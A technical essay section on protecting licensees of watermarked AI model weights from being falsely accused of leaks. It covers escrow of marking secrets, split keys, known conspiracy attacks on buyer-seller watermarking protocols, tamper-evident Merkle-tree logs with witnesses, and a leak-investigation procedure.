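A reference copy lets the developer delete its stored copies and still have an original for file comparisons. But it is also another copy that could leak. If the agent can open it and has a 0.1% yearly risk of leaking it, the odds in case C fall from 50:1 to about 8:1, and the probability that the leak came through licensee 17 falls from 98% to 89%. Encrypting the copy under two keys, one held by the agent and one by licensee 17, removes most of this risk. Licensee 17 could then refuse to unlock the copy in a dispute, but the arbiter could take that refusal into account.

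Giving a third party a share of the key helps only if the key can't be recovered without that share. In the 3-of-5 scheme, giving an agent one share changes little, because the developer's other four holders can still recover the key. The developer should instead divide the key into two halves, give one to the agent and split its own half among its five holders. If the agent has a 5% chance of compromise, independent of the developer's, the total risk of compromise falls from 0.12% to 0.006%. Even if one administrator manages all five laptops, the risk falls from 5.1% to about 0.26%. The agent needs a secure backup of its half, because losing that half would stop all marking and testing.

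### Generating secrets or receiving them

An agent that generates the marking secrets protects licensee 17 much better than one that receives them from the developer. Suppose the release team generates 40 seeds on Monday, sends them to the agent on Tuesday and deletes its own copies. The 13 people in the inventory had access to the seeds on Monday, and any of them could have photographed all 40, which fit on about one typed page. The agent can certify that it has kept the seeds safe since Tuesday, but it doesn't know whether anyone copied them on Monday, and the developer cannot prove that no other copy exists.

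If half of the insiders who might frame licensee 17 had kept the seeds, the developer's yearly risk in case A would fall only to 0.25%. The probability that a leak came through licensee 17 would then be 80%. Nobody could check whether "half" was the right figure.

*Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) considers a similar choice for watermarks in text that language models write. AI providers could give their private keys to an independent clearing-house, or the clearing-house could create the keys and issue them to the providers. The paper argues that providers lose more control over certification under the second arrangement. But they still hold the keys, so to prevent framing, the agent must send the secret directly to the marking enclave, where the developer's staff cannot read it.

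Trigger-and-response marks need one more step, because the method of Nasery and colleagues chooses responses using the unmarked model, which the agent should not have. The agent can send a random seed to the enclave, where the marking program uses it to derive the trigger-and-response pairs and returns them to the agent encrypted. The developer's staff can still embed their own marks, but those will not match the agent's lists.

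### What a seller and an authority can do together

If the developer has the weights and the agent has the secrets, they can still make licensee 17's copy together. Cryptographers studied this weakness in the early 2000s in protocols for selling images and other media. Memon and Wong's protocol hides the marked copy from the seller. It relies on an outside party, called a watermark certification authority, to generate each buyer's mark and send it to the buyer encrypted.

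Choi, Sakurai and Park (2003), in *Does It Need Trusted Third Party?*, pointed out that having an authority issue the marks protects buyers only if the authority is honest and "memoryless", meaning that it forgets each mark after issuing it. They described a conspiracy attack, in which a seller colludes with the authority or a judge to recreate a buyer's copy. Later papers call this the conspiracy problem.

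Goi, Phan and colleagues (2004), in *Cryptanalysis of Two Anonymous Buyer-Seller Watermarking Protocols*, showed how little the attack requires. In an anonymous version of Memon and Wong's protocol, the three parties know different things:

- The seller knows the original work, its own tracking mark and the secret order into which it shuffled the buyer's mark.
- The authority knows the buyer's mark, because it generated it.
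- The buyer has the finished copy and the private key that decrypts it.

If the authority tells the seller the buyer's mark, the seller can shuffle it into the same order and embed it in the original. In the earlier numerical example, the seller knows the original value, 490, and which entry in the buyer's list it used there, and the authority knows that this entry is 102. Together they can calculate the value in the buyer's copy, 490 × 1.02 = 499.8, without breaking any encryption or using the buyer's private key. Goi and colleagues considered it impossible to stop the authority from keeping the mark, because the authority creates it.

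Choi and colleagues had tried to solve the problem by hiding the buyer's choice of mark from the authority. The authority encrypts several marks and sends them to the buyer, who picks one, adds a second layer of encryption and sends it back. The authority removes its own layer without seeing the mark underneath, and the buyer then removes the second layer.

Goi and colleagues broke this protocol in two ways. First, part of each encrypted mark passed through the exchange unchanged, so the authority could use that part to identify the mark. Better encryption would fix this, but it would not prevent the second attack. To make a purchase, the buyer has to give the seller the chosen mark, encrypted with the buyer's public key. The authority produced that same encrypted mark earlier, so if the seller sends it back, the authority can look it up in a table and find the original mark.

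### Several authorities, or none

Goi and colleagues proposed that buyers generate their own marks. A certification authority signs and stores only the encrypted version. In a dispute, the judge orders the buyer to disclose the mark, encrypts it again and compares the result with the stored version. If they differ, the judge finds the buyer guilty of supplying a false mark. Otherwise, the judge looks for the mark in the leaked copy.

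If the buyer generates the mark, the seller and the authority can't recreate the copy, but a dishonest buyer can choose a mark that is easy to remove. Poh and Martin (2008), in *On the (In)security of Two Buyer-Seller Watermarking Protocols*, say that Memon and Wong used an authority for that reason. A buyer can prove that a mark is well formed without revealing it, but other researchers have found such schemes more complicated than using a trusted third party. Poh and Martin recommend avoiding buyer-generated marks until somebody finds a simpler check.

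Poh and Martin also examined two protocols from 2007 that were supposed to remove the watermark authority. In both, the organisation that issued digital certificates had to decrypt the buyer's mark and encrypt it again, so it could keep the mark and give it to the seller. They concluded that designers should state whom a protocol trusts. If everyone accepts that an authority is fully trustworthy, they argue, conspiracy may not be a problem. A model licence should likewise name every company that handles marking secrets in readable form, including a cloud host or a testing firm.

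The buyer could cheat in those protocols too, by intercepting messages so that the copy carried one mark and the records contained another. After a leak, the arbiter would look for the recorded mark, fail to find it and clear the buyer. To prevent this, the developer and the agent should authenticate their messages, and the marking program should test each finished copy against the agent's list before encrypting it.

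Adding independent parties makes collusion harder. *PSUM* (2017), a design for distributing media between users' computers, uses a monitor to protect buyers from framing by the merchant. A separate judge takes part only in disputes and stores nothing. The paper cites a 1999 proof that efficient exchanges cannot be completely fair without a third party that both sides trust.

But each new party can also collude. *Collusion-resistant and privacy-preserving P2P multimedia distribution based on recombined fingerprinting* (2017) considers a merchant who works with the monitor, or with one of the proxies that pass on the files, to uncover a buyer's identity. The paper dismisses the possibility of the tracing authority leaking a buyer's mark, because it assumes that everyone trusts the authority.

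Two agents could each generate 50 of the 100 pairs in licensee 17's marked copy. A copy made by the developer and one dishonest agent would fail the other agent's test. If the developer and each agent have an independent 5% yearly risk of compromise, the risk that all three are compromised in the same year is 0.0125%, compared with 0.25% for the developer and a single agent. If one agent closes, the other's 50 pairs are still enough to trace a leak. The developer has to pay a second fee, sign a second contract and vet another company's staff.

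*Lime* (2014) describes how oblivious transfer can replace an authority. The sender offers two versions of each piece of a file, and the recipient receives one without the sender learning which. In an earlier protocol of this kind, the sender could cheat by putting the same mark in both versions. *Lime* adds a signed message stating the mark, which the recipient can read and check.

If a developer used this method for a model with 80 layers, the licensee could choose among 2<sup>80</sup> different copies, far more than the developer needs. The developer would have to send two versions of every layer, or 280 gigabytes in total. It would also need a mark that it could embed separately in each layer, so it couldn't use ordinary trigger-and-response training.

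### Marks that move to another model

A mark that correctly identifies licensee 17 can still support a false accusation if it was copied from a different model. Poh and Martin call this the unbinding problem. A seller who finds a leaked copy of a cheap work can extract the buyer's mark, embed it in a more valuable work, and accuse the buyer of leaking both. *An efficient and anonymous buyer-seller watermarking protocol* (Lei, Yu and colleagues, 2004) fixed this weakness in Memon and Wong's protocol.

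Suppose licensee 17 leaked a small, old model, and the developer learned its trigger prompts during the investigation. Someone at the developer could then train the same pairs into the 70-billion-parameter model and release it. Licensee 17 would appear to have leaked both models, and the real leak would make the false accusation more believable.

One of the 2007 protocols used a signature that covered both the mark and the purchase agreement:

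$$\mathrm{Sig}_B\big(H(H(W), H(AGR))\big)$$

Here $W$ is the mark, $AGR$ is the agreement, $H$ is a hash function and $\mathrm{Sig}_B$ is the buyer's signature. Changing either the mark or the agreement changes the hash, so the signature no longer matches. For a model, the agent can generate a new secret for each version and give licensee 17 only a hash of it. Licensee 17 signs that hash together with the licence and the version number. If the old model's pairs later appear in the new one, the signed records show that they do not belong there.

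This is a reason for the developer not to reuse marks when it updates its model, even though reuse is convenient. A signed record does not reveal a forgery that puts the right mark into another copy of the right version, so the developer and the agent still have to keep the weights and secrets apart.

### An investigation for licensee 17

Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* (2021) provides a starting point for the release procedure, although it was written for online software. A customer who wants the deposited material sends the agent a sworn statement. The supplier then has ten business days to object. If it does, the agent holds the material until the parties agree or an arbitrator decides.

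In a leak investigation, the developer makes the request and the licensee may object. The agent should release only a test's result, so that nobody else learns the secrets. Suppose the agent generated 100 pairs for each licensee and holds them all.

1. Request. An officer of the developer signs a statement of where and when the suspect file appeared. The agent downloads the file itself on the same day, because the site might remove it and because a file from the developer might have come from the developer's own store. The agent records the file's hash and tests it offline with 50 pairs from each licensee's list. Licensee 17's pairs match.

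2. Notice. The agent informs licensee 17 and the developer at the same time and sends both of them the request, the hash and the first result. Licensee 17 has ten business days to appoint an expert or object, for example because the developer never delivered this version. An arbitrator decides any objection on written evidence by a fixed deadline, so that a guilty licensee cannot block the test indefinitely. Meanwhile the developer can ask the site to remove the file, which does not require knowing who leaked it.

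3. Test. The agent runs the test program that the parties approved in the contract, using the 50 reserved pairs from each list and the agreed pass mark. Both sides' experts can see the scores but not the prompts. Suppose the suspect copy gives 47 of licensee 17's 50 expected responses and at most three from any other list. With a 1.4% chance of a random match per prompt, an unrelated list should produce 0.7 matches on average. A score of three on one of the other 39 lists is therefore unremarkable.

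4. Result. The agent signs a report with the date, the scores for all 40 lists and the hashes of the file and the test program. Both sides receive it at the same time. The report identifies licensee 17's mark but gives no opinion on which side the copy came from.

5. Return or destruction. The agent wipes the test machine, returns the lists to its vault and keeps the suspect file under seal until the dispute ends. If anyone else has seen a prompt, the agent never relies on it again.

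The parties would have to change two of the template's standard terms. Under the first, the agent has no duty to establish the facts behind a request, although it may test whether deposited software works. A marking agreement has to require the agent to run the leak test. Under the second, the supplier has 60 days after the agreement ends to collect its material, and the agent may then delete it. Returning marking secrets would let the developer make every licensee's copy, and deleting them would make it impossible to trace old copies that still run. The agent should need both sides' consent to return or delete them.

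### Paying and checking the agent

The developer could pressure an agent that depends on it for business. Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026), a guide from an escrow provider, reports that suppliers usually pay the setup fee and customers pay the annual fee and the cost of technical checks. But a developer with 40 licensees would probably choose one agent for all of them, and it could move all 40 agreements elsewhere after a result it disliked. Escrow London's template also lets the agent do other business with either side.

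A developer could copy an arrangement from the domain name system, where companies that register domain names must deposit certain records with an outside agent. According to ICANN's *Accredited Registrars*, they can use ICANN's designated agent for free or pay for another that ICANN has approved. For marked models, the developer and its licensees could approve the agent jointly, pay it several years in advance and require both sides' consent to dismiss it.

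Escrow agents also typically resist liability for releasing material, according to the legal guide *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements Drafting and Negotiating*. Escrow London's template caps the agent's total liability at the annual fees, and Escode puts a typical annual fee at £1,400 to £1,850. Under a similar cap, an agent that leaked licensee 17's secret might owe no more than £1,850, even if the leak led to a false accusation that cost the licensee far more. A marking agreement should set a much higher cap for disclosed secrets and require insurance to cover it.

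The agent's location matters because governments can restrict who may handle a model. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for customers worldwide, reportedly in response to a US directive that limited access to US nationals, even among Anthropic's staff (Solicitors Journal, *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts*, 2026). A similar directive could suddenly prevent a foreign agent from opening a reference copy. An agent that holds only marking secrets would probably be less exposed, but it would still need permission to test the suspect weights.

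A court might also order the agent to disclose what it holds. Under ICANN's escrow terms, the agent must warn ICANN and the company that made the deposit, unless the law forbids the warning, and must support their efforts to resist or limit the order. Licensee 17 should have the same right to a warning.

Models on classified networks, such as o3 at Los Alamos, might require an agent whose staff have security clearance. Escode advises customers to look for ISO 27001 certification, but this covers how a company manages information security and does not authorise its staff to see classified material. The agent could solve this by keeping only the secrets in its own vault and sending a cleared employee to run any test on government premises.

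Agents can also leave the business. In 2023, domain registrars that used NCC Group had to prepare to move to another agent within months, according to ICANN's *Registrar Data Escrow Agent Transition Resources*. Escrow London's template allows the agent to withdraw on 60 days' notice. A marking agent should transfer its secrets directly from its hardware security module (HSM) to its successor's, so that nobody can read them in transit. If the agent becomes insolvent, a liquidator may take control of its equipment, so the HSM should also require an outside key holder's approval before it releases anything.

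An escrow agent that serves several developers could hold secrets for hundreds of licensees, which makes it an attractive target. One way to check it is a surprise examination, as used in US investment regulation. Advisers with custody of clients' assets must generally keep them with a qualified custodian and have an independent accountant carry out a surprise examination each year, according to Mayer Brown's *SEC Proposes Modernization Of Adviser And Fund Custody Rules* (2026). An examiner could likewise visit the escrow agent without warning and compare the HSM's records with the signed requests. This would reveal unauthorised uses of the HSM, but it could miss a secret that somebody had copied elsewhere, because the original would still be in place.

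### AI escrow services in 2026

Several companies now offer escrow for AI models, which they describe as a way to keep a model available if the supplier fails. Codekeeper's *AI escrow* offers daily copies of models, prompts and workflows from $599 a month. Customers receive the material if the supplier becomes insolvent, stops supporting the product or seriously breaches the contract. Escode's version covers weights, training settings and access keys. ITWeb's *Is escrow necessary or relevant to AI?* also presents escrow as protection for customers against losing an AI provider. None of these descriptions mentions marking secrets.

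The Weight Custody Manifest comes closer because it involves a custodian. However, the custodian releases keys to the weights, and published accounts of the standard do not mention marking secrets either. The standard is also at an early stage, and Help Net Security describes the release as a developer preview.

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the broker checks each request against a manifest it has already approved, so a requester cannot gain access by supplying a different policy with valid signatures. This rule would suit a marking agent, which could release its seeds only to a marking program that the developer and the licensees had approved in advance.

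Using an ordinary AI escrow service for marking secrets could make framing easier. If the escrow agent already holds the unmarked weights in case the developer fails, adding the secrets would let it reproduce any licensee's marked copy by itself. The weights and the secrets also need different release conditions. A customer needs the model if the developer becomes insolvent, but one that also received the secrets could remove its own mark or frame the other licensees.

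Automatic deposits can also expose marking secrets to the escrow agent. Codekeeper and Escode can copy material from code-sharing services such as GitHub every day, so if an engineer leaves a file of seeds beside the marking code, the agent may receive it by the next day. A developer that wants both kinds of protection should use separate agents and check every automatic deposit for marking secrets.

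## Keeping logs that the licensee can check

Split keys and an escrow agent make it harder to rebuild licensee 17's copy in secret. But after a leak, licensee 17 still has to trust the developer and the agent when they say nobody did so. A log of every relevant action would help, provided the developer can't edit it without being detected. The logs in the original inventory fell well short of this standard.

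### Events to record

The log has to cover anything that could produce a marked copy, and anything that could hide the fact that somebody had produced one.

| Event | What the entry should show besides the time and the account |
|---|---|
| Creation of a marking secret | A hash of the secret, the device that created it |
| Use of a marking secret | The purpose, the device's running count of uses |
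| Build of a marked copy | The marking program's hash, the recipient's public key, a commitment to the finished file |
| Read or export of stored weights | Which file, how many bytes, where they went |
| Deletion | Which file or secret, who witnessed it |
| Change of permission | Who gained access to what, who approved it |
| Emergency access | The reason, who opened the account, everything they did with it |
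| Detection run | The suspect file's hash, whose marks the test covered |

Detection runs belong on the list because they use largely the same secrets as marking, so an insider who wants licensee 17's secret can pretend to be running a test. Records of these runs also show when the developer first had a suspect file. If somebody tested a file for licensee 17's mark three days before the file appeared on a download site, the developer would have to explain where it came from.

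Suppose licensee 17 replaces its private key, can no longer open its encrypted copy of the model, and asks for a new copy. The entry for the new build might look like this, with the hashes shortened.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Entry | 48,213 |
| Time | 14 May 2026, 09:12:07 UTC |
| Event | Build of a marked copy, version 2.2 |
| Licensee | 17 |
| Secret | e41c, second use |
| Accounts | Operator 3, with approval from custodian 1 and register holder 2 |
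| Marking program | 7b90 |
| Recipient's public key | c2d8 |
| Commitment to the file | 15fa |
| Reason | Licensee 17 asked for a new copy on 12 May |

Licensee 17 can check some of this against its own records. It knows whether it asked for a new copy on 12 May, and it can hash its own public key and compare.

### Chaining the entries

An ordinary log is just a file, and an administrator who can add to it can usually change it too. In a hash chain, the logging program stores a value next to each entry, computed from that entry and the value before it:

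$$C_i = H(C_{i-1} \,\|\, X_i)$$

$X_i$ is the entry, $C_{i-1}$ is the previous value and $H$ is a hash function. The example below uses three entries and invented four-character hashes.

| Entry | Original value | Value if entry 2 is different |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Release team delivers version 2.2 to licensee 17 | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| 2. Support engineer 4 copies licensee 17's model to a drive | 9c02 | d855 |
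| 3. Nightly backup runs | 71be | 0e6f |

Suppose the engineer edits entry 2 so that it mentions only a fault report. The new text hashes to d855, but the log still has 9c02 beside it, and anyone who repeats the calculation will notice the mismatch. If the engineer changes 9c02 to d855, entry 3 no longer matches it.

An operator who controls the whole file can change an entry and recalculate every value after it. The result, 3fa1, d855, 0e6f, is a valid chain, and only somebody who kept the old final value, 71be, can tell that it is false. The developer should therefore regularly send the latest value to all 40 licensees, perhaps once a week, and also publish it where the developer cannot withdraw it. With a weekly schedule, the operator can still rewrite an entry for up to a week after it is made.

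### Entries written before a break-in

Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed a way to protect old entries on a machine that an intruder may later take over. The machine starts with a secret key $A_0$, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. It maintains a hash chain, and for each chain value $Y_j$ it computes

$$Z_j = \mathrm{MAC}_{A_j}(Y_j), \qquad A_{j+1} = H(A_j)$$

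MAC stands for message authentication code, a checksum that only somebody with the key can compute. After each entry, the machine hashes the key to get the next key and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in after entry 5,000 finds only the key for entry 5,001. Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so the intruder cannot forge entry 5,000 or any earlier entry. The trusted machine can compute every key from $A_0$ and will detect any change.

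Schneier and Kelsey note that the method can reveal that somebody deleted entries but cannot prevent it. They also note that it does not protect entries written after the break-in, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes.

Anyone who has $A_0$ can write a false history that passes every check. If the developer keeps this key, the log protects the developer from intruders but doesn't protect licensee 17 from the developer. The method also assumes that the operator of the logging machine is honest until something goes wrong. The developer is that operator, so even if the escrow agent keeps $A_0$, the developer could have saved a copy on the first day.

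Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that machines record each other's latest chain values. If the release store, the delivery server and the support machine did this every hour, anyone rewriting the support machine's log would also have to rewrite the other two logs.

### Short proofs from a long log

To check one old entry in a hash chain, licensee 17 needs every entry from that one to the latest published value. For a log of 80 million events, that could take 800 megabytes, according to Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. Their prototype needs about three kilobytes because it arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree.

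In a log with four entries, $d_0$ to $d_3$, the logging program hashes each entry to get $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. It then hashes these in pairs to get $g = H(a \,\|\, b)$ and $h = H(c \,\|\, d)$, and hashes those to get the root, $k = H(g \,\|\, h)$. The developer signs and publishes $k$. To prove that $d_2$ is in the log, the developer sends licensee 17 $d_2$, $d$ and $g$. Licensee 17 hashes $d_2$ to get $c$, hashes $c$ with $d$ to get $h$, and hashes $g$ with $h$. If the result is $k$, the entry is in the log.

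Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, because 2<sup>20</sup> is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 640 bytes long.

The same tree can show that the log has only grown. Suppose it now has seven entries, as in an example in *RFC 9162* by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, which specifies Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates with which websites prove their identity. The new root is $H(k \,\|\, l)$, where $l$ covers the three new entries. Licensee 17 kept $k$ from last week, so the developer only needs to send $l$, and licensee 17 can compute the new root itself. If somebody had changed $d_2$ since then, the new root would no longer be built from $k$, and the developer could not find an $l$ for which $H(k \,\|\, l)$ equals that root. For a million entries, such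 a consistency proof takes at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

Somebody has to ask for these proofs because, as Crosby and Wallach point out, an operator who knows that nobody will ever check a particular root can tamper with the entries under it. Not every licensee needs to check every root. If each of the 40 licensees checks a random tenth of the weekly roots, the chance that nobody checks a given root is 0.9<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.5%.

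### Showing everyone the same log

A dishonest developer could keep two logs, one for its auditor that records that the support engineer copied licensee 17's model, and one for licensee 17 that omits this. Each log stays consistent with its own earlier versions, so neither the auditor nor the licensee notices the discrepancy. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that Certificate Transparency has this weakness and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

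The usual remedy is to use outside witnesses, which are independent organisations that each receive every new root, check that it extends the last one they signed, and add their own signature. Licensee 17 accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. If the licensee requires three signatures out of five, any two groups of three share at least one witness, so the developer would need at least one witness willing to sign two conflicting roots. If the licensee requires four out of five, the developer would need at least three such witnesses, but the log would stop if two witnesses were offline.

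In the example in *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these signatures, the witness signs a text containing only the log's name, number of entries and root. Witnesses therefore learn nothing about the licensees. They also cannot judge whether an entry is true, as transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains.

The public witness networks are still young. Transparency.dev reports that 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small machines built for witnessing, are running with trusted custodians. Google operates test and staging witnesses but was still preparing its production witness in April 2026, and IPng's *Certificate Transparency* lists its production witness as under construction. A developer could instead ask its escrow agent, an auditor and a few licensees to act as witnesses, and the licensees at least have a good reason to do this honestly.

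### Accesses that never reach the log

All these methods can show that nobody altered the recorded entries, but they cannot show that the developer recorded every access. *SoK*, a survey of such systems by Alexander Hicks (2023), explains that if the cryptography is sound, the remaining threat is an operator who interferes with what reaches the log. Crosby and Wallach also have to trust whoever submits the events.

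Certificate Transparency avoids this problem by relying on browsers, which are meant to refuse any certificate that isn't in a log. An unlogged certificate would then be nearly useless to a forger. But a leaked model runs just as well if nobody logged its creation, and the people who download it won't ask for proof that it was logged.

The developer can come closer to completeness by making the log entry a condition of using the key. Cheval, Moreira and Ryan (2023), in *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)*, describe a method called transparent decryption, in which several trustees hold shares of a decryption key and use them only for requests already in the log. For marking secrets, a hardware security module (HSM) could play the trustee's part:

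1. Somebody who wants to build licensee 17's copy enters a request in the log.
2. They send the HSM the request, the log's new root, a proof that the request is under that root, and a proof that the root extends the last one the HSM saw.
3. The HSM checks both proofs. If they are correct, it stores the new root and releases the secret, encrypted, to the marking enclave.

Licensee 17 can also send the HSM a random number, which the HSM signs together with its stored root. If the developer has given the HSM one log and licensee 17 another, the roots won't match.

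Cheval and colleagues used an automatic proving tool to verify that anyone whose secret has been revealed will find the request in the log, as long as the trustees behave correctly. If the log is unavailable or inconsistent, they recommend assuming that the decryption happened. A licence could adopt the same rule. If the developer couldn't produce a valid log for March, an arbiter would assume that somebody may have rebuilt the copy that month.

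*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a key service for private data. Users can check that the service's access policy and software appear in a public log, which lets them see which programs may use a key. Licensee 17 also needs a log entry for each time a program uses one.

Counters offer a simple second check. The HSM adds one to a counter whenever it uses a marking secret, and nobody can turn it back. If the counter stands at 43 and the log lists 40 original builds and two replacements, one use is missing from the log. Murdoch (2010) suggested using the transaction counters in bank cards to catch fraud in much the same way.

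Network equipment can keep a separate record of large transfers, though this would not reveal the theft of a seed, which is much smaller. If the record shows 35 gigabytes leaving the support machine on a day when the log has no export, somebody has copied a file the size of licensee 17's four-bit model.

Different people should manage the network records, the log and the release store. Murdoch and Anderson, in *Security Protocols and Evidence*, recommend designing systems so that an attacker who defeats the system does not automatically defeat the evidence. If the same four platform administrators run everything, an attacker who steals one of their accounts can take a copy and hide the traces.

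These measures don't cover some leaks, such as those that involve physical attacks or secrets that somebody kept from before the HSM was installed. Compromised logging software can also record a build as a detection run, and the tree will preserve the false entry. On its first day, the log should list the copies and secrets that already existed and everyone who could read them, so that nobody later assumes the risk began with the log.

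### What a missing entry is worth

Suppose licensee 17's copy leaks and the developer's log records no build, read or export that could explain it. The more easily someone at the developer could have avoided leaving an entry, the less this counts against licensee 17.

The table uses invented percentages and starts from case A, where the probability that the leak came through licensee 17 was 67%. It leaves out any effect the design has on how likely a leak is to occur.

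| Design | How a leak through the developer could leave no entry | Chance of that | Probability that the leak came through licensee 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editable log, or a hash chain whose values nobody outside has | Somebody removes the entry and recalculates the rest | 90% | 69% |
| Forward-secure log (Schneier and Kelsey's method) | Somebody kept an early key, or worked where nothing logged them | 70% | 74% |
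| Merkle log with witnesses | Somebody worked where nothing logged them | 60% | 77% |
| HSM that requires a log entry first, with counters | Somebody used a secret or copy from outside the HSM, or broke into it | 10% | 95% |

The Merkle log does only a little better than the editable one here, despite its much stronger mathematics, because most of the risk comes from accesses it never records. The 95% in the last row could also easily change. If licensee 17's expert finds that old secrets were stored on an ordinary server for two years before the HSM was installed, the 10% might become 40%, and the probability would fall to 83%. The expert should spend more time on questions like that than on the hash functions.

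A log entry that counts against the developer is useful in every design, even one that lets the developer edit the log, because the developer is unlikely to have invented it.

### What licensee 17 may see

Licensee 17 wants every entry about its own copy, and the developer doesn't want to show it entries about the other 39 customers. Crosby and Wallach's method for this is called Merkle aggregation. Each entry carries a set of flags, one per licensee, and each hash higher in the tree carries the flags of everything below it. The developer sends licensee 17 the entries that have licensee 17's flag. For every other branch, it sends only the top hash and that hash's flags. If none of those branches has licensee 17's flag, the list is complete.

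Forty flags fit in five bytes, so storing them with each 32-byte hash makes the proofs about 16% longer. Entries that affect every licensee, such as a read of the unmarked weights or a change to the marking code, should carry all 40 flags.

Whoever submits an entry still has to flag it correctly. If a build of licensee 17's copy carried licensee 18's flag, it would be missing from licensee 17's list, although licensee 18 might notice an entry it didn't recognize. The developer also has to fix the set of flags when it creates the log, so it should include spare flags for new customers. The flags on the omitted branches show licensee 17 roughly when other licensees were active. If that reveals too much, the developer can keep a separate tree for each licensee and put the 40 roots in the main log.

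Customers' names need more care than numbers, because anyone can hash a list of likely customers and compare the results with plain hashes in the log. Alexander Hicks describes systems that use a verifiable random function instead. Only the holder of a secret key can compute the function's output, but the holder can prove to others that it is correct. The developer can also encrypt each entry so that only the licensee it concerns can read it. The timing and length of encrypted entries may still reveal something, so the developer might release them in weekly batches.

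Redaction gives the developer another chance to hide things, and Hicks warns that an operator can abuse it by claiming commercial confidentiality. An outside auditor who can see the full entries should compare a random sample of them with what the licensees received.

### Customers as auditors

Murdoch proposed involving bank customers in audit because he thought the banks' internal audit was not working. One of his examples was Alain Job, who said fraudsters had withdrawn £2,100 from his account at cash machines while he still had his card. The bank had destroyed the card and the audit logs.

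In another case, closer to the framing of a licensee, Santander suggested that a man had stolen £10,000 from his fiancée's account. He cleared his name only a year later, when the police arrested a bank worker for fraud. In a third dispute, the bank wrote that someone had used the genuine card and the correct PIN to authorise the payments. The customer's receipt from the shop was better evidence than this summary of the bank's records, because it carried a code meaning that nobody had entered a PIN.

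Murdoch proposed keeping a hash chain of the events on each customer's account, printing its value on the customer's statement and publishing the top of the hash tree somewhere else. A model developer could send each licensee a similar statement every quarter, with the log's latest root, the number of times the HSM has used the licensee's secret, and the entries themselves. If licensee 17 asked for one replacement copy and the statement shows two, its staff will notice at once, whereas an auditor might see two ordinary entries with the right approvals.

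Murdoch and Anderson also want designers to test their evidence procedures before a dispute. The developer could invent a licensee 41, build a copy for it and see whether the auditor can trace the build from the log alone. Financial Cryptography's *Why Dispute Resolution is hard* (2014) argues that people promise this kind of testing and then neglect it, and recommends checks that run automatically during normal use instead. For instance, licensee 17's software could verify the proofs in each quarterly statement when it arrives.

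The same article raises a more serious objection to another of Murdoch and Anderson's principles, that a system should allow public disclosure of all its data and the keys needed to authenticate that data. Criminals, it argues, could then use the courts to obtain their victims' secrets. With marked models, anyone who learned licensee 17's detection key could probably frame that licensee. The developer could avoid this danger by following Murdoch and Anderson's design for bank cards, which gives the audit log separate keys from the payments. If the developer signs its log with keys that play no part in marking, it can disclose everything needed to check the log and keep the marking secrets private.

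### How long to keep the log

The log should last for as long as the developer might accuse somebody over a marked copy, which could be years after the licence ends. The delivery server keeps its download log for 90 days, which is far too short. Storage limits don't justify deleting the log sooner, because a million entries of 500 bytes each take up 500 megabytes, less than 1% of the size of one marked copy.

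Hicks recommends storing logs independently of the system they describe, since people may need them after the system's operator has shut down. The escrow agent could hold a full copy of the log in case the developer closes, along with the software and public keys needed to read and check it.

If the developer has to delete some entries, perhaps because they contain personal data about its staff, Crosby and Wallach's tree lets it prove that it deleted nothing else. Each entry could carry an agreed expiry date, and each branch could carry the latest expiry date among the entries below it. The developer may remove a branch once that date has passed, keeping only the branch's hash and date. Entries about secrets, builds and exports should not expire while an accusation is possible.

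### Public logs of signed AI models

AI developers can already use a public transparency log, but for a different purpose. Sigstore is a set of tools for signing software, and in 2025 Google announced a version for AI models, developed with NVIDIA, the security company HiddenLayer and OpenSSF. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the training system obtains a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into an append-only log, which the developer can monitor for models that a rogue insider has signed in its name.

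This log records only signatures, not who read the weights, copied them or used a marking secret. An insider framing licensee 17 would have no reason to sign the copy. Google also notes that the guarantee assumes nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. Not every signed model appears in the public log, because OpenSSF's format also accepts private keys and private Sigstore installations.

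Signing marked copies in the public log could harm licensees, because a stranger with a leaked file could look up its signature and guess from the date which customer had received it. A developer would do better to sign each release of its marking program in that log. Licensee 17 could then check that the program hash in its log entry, 7b90, belongs to a version the developer publicly released under its own name.

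## Making, testing and answering an accusation

When a developer learns that a public file carries licensee 17's mark, it has to decide what to say, to whom and how soon. Good logs will help later, but the first people to investigate a leak often include some who could have caused it. The procedure proposed below is meant to limit those people's influence. It assumes a written licence and an arbiter (a judge or an arbitrator).

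### From a leaked file to a conclusion

1. Preserve the file. The escrow agent, or another outsider if there is no agent, downloads and hashes the file, as in the escrow procedure, and notes which account posted it. The agent also asks the site to keep its upload records, which may show where the file was sent from. Everybody then works on copies.

2. Freeze the developer's keys and logs. Somebody who is not among the 32 people in the inventory stops all use of the marking secrets, suspends automatic deletion and copies every log and list of permissions. With the delivery server's 90-day log, each day of delay can lose a day of evidence. If an intruder may still be in the systems, the security team should copy the affected machines and then lock the intruder out.

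3. Read the mark independently. The agent's test with reserved prompts does this. The examiner should also receive some control files without knowing which is which, such as the unmarked model and a copy made for the invented licensee 41. If the test finds licensee 17's mark in the unmarked model, the test is faulty.

4. Disclose the developer's custody. An officer of the developer signs a list of every copy that existed, every person and program able to obtain or remake one, every known security incident, and every earlier test for licensee 17's mark. The list runs from the creation of the marking secret to the day the file appeared. Licensee 17 receives it before it has to answer, because it can't ask about a support machine it has never heard of.

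5. Hear the licensee. Licensee 17 explains who could read its copy, whether it fine-tuned or converted the model, where it sent copies and whether anyone has broken into its systems. It also has to preserve its own logs. The notice should go to its lawyers and not to the administrators of the model server, one of whom may be the leaker.

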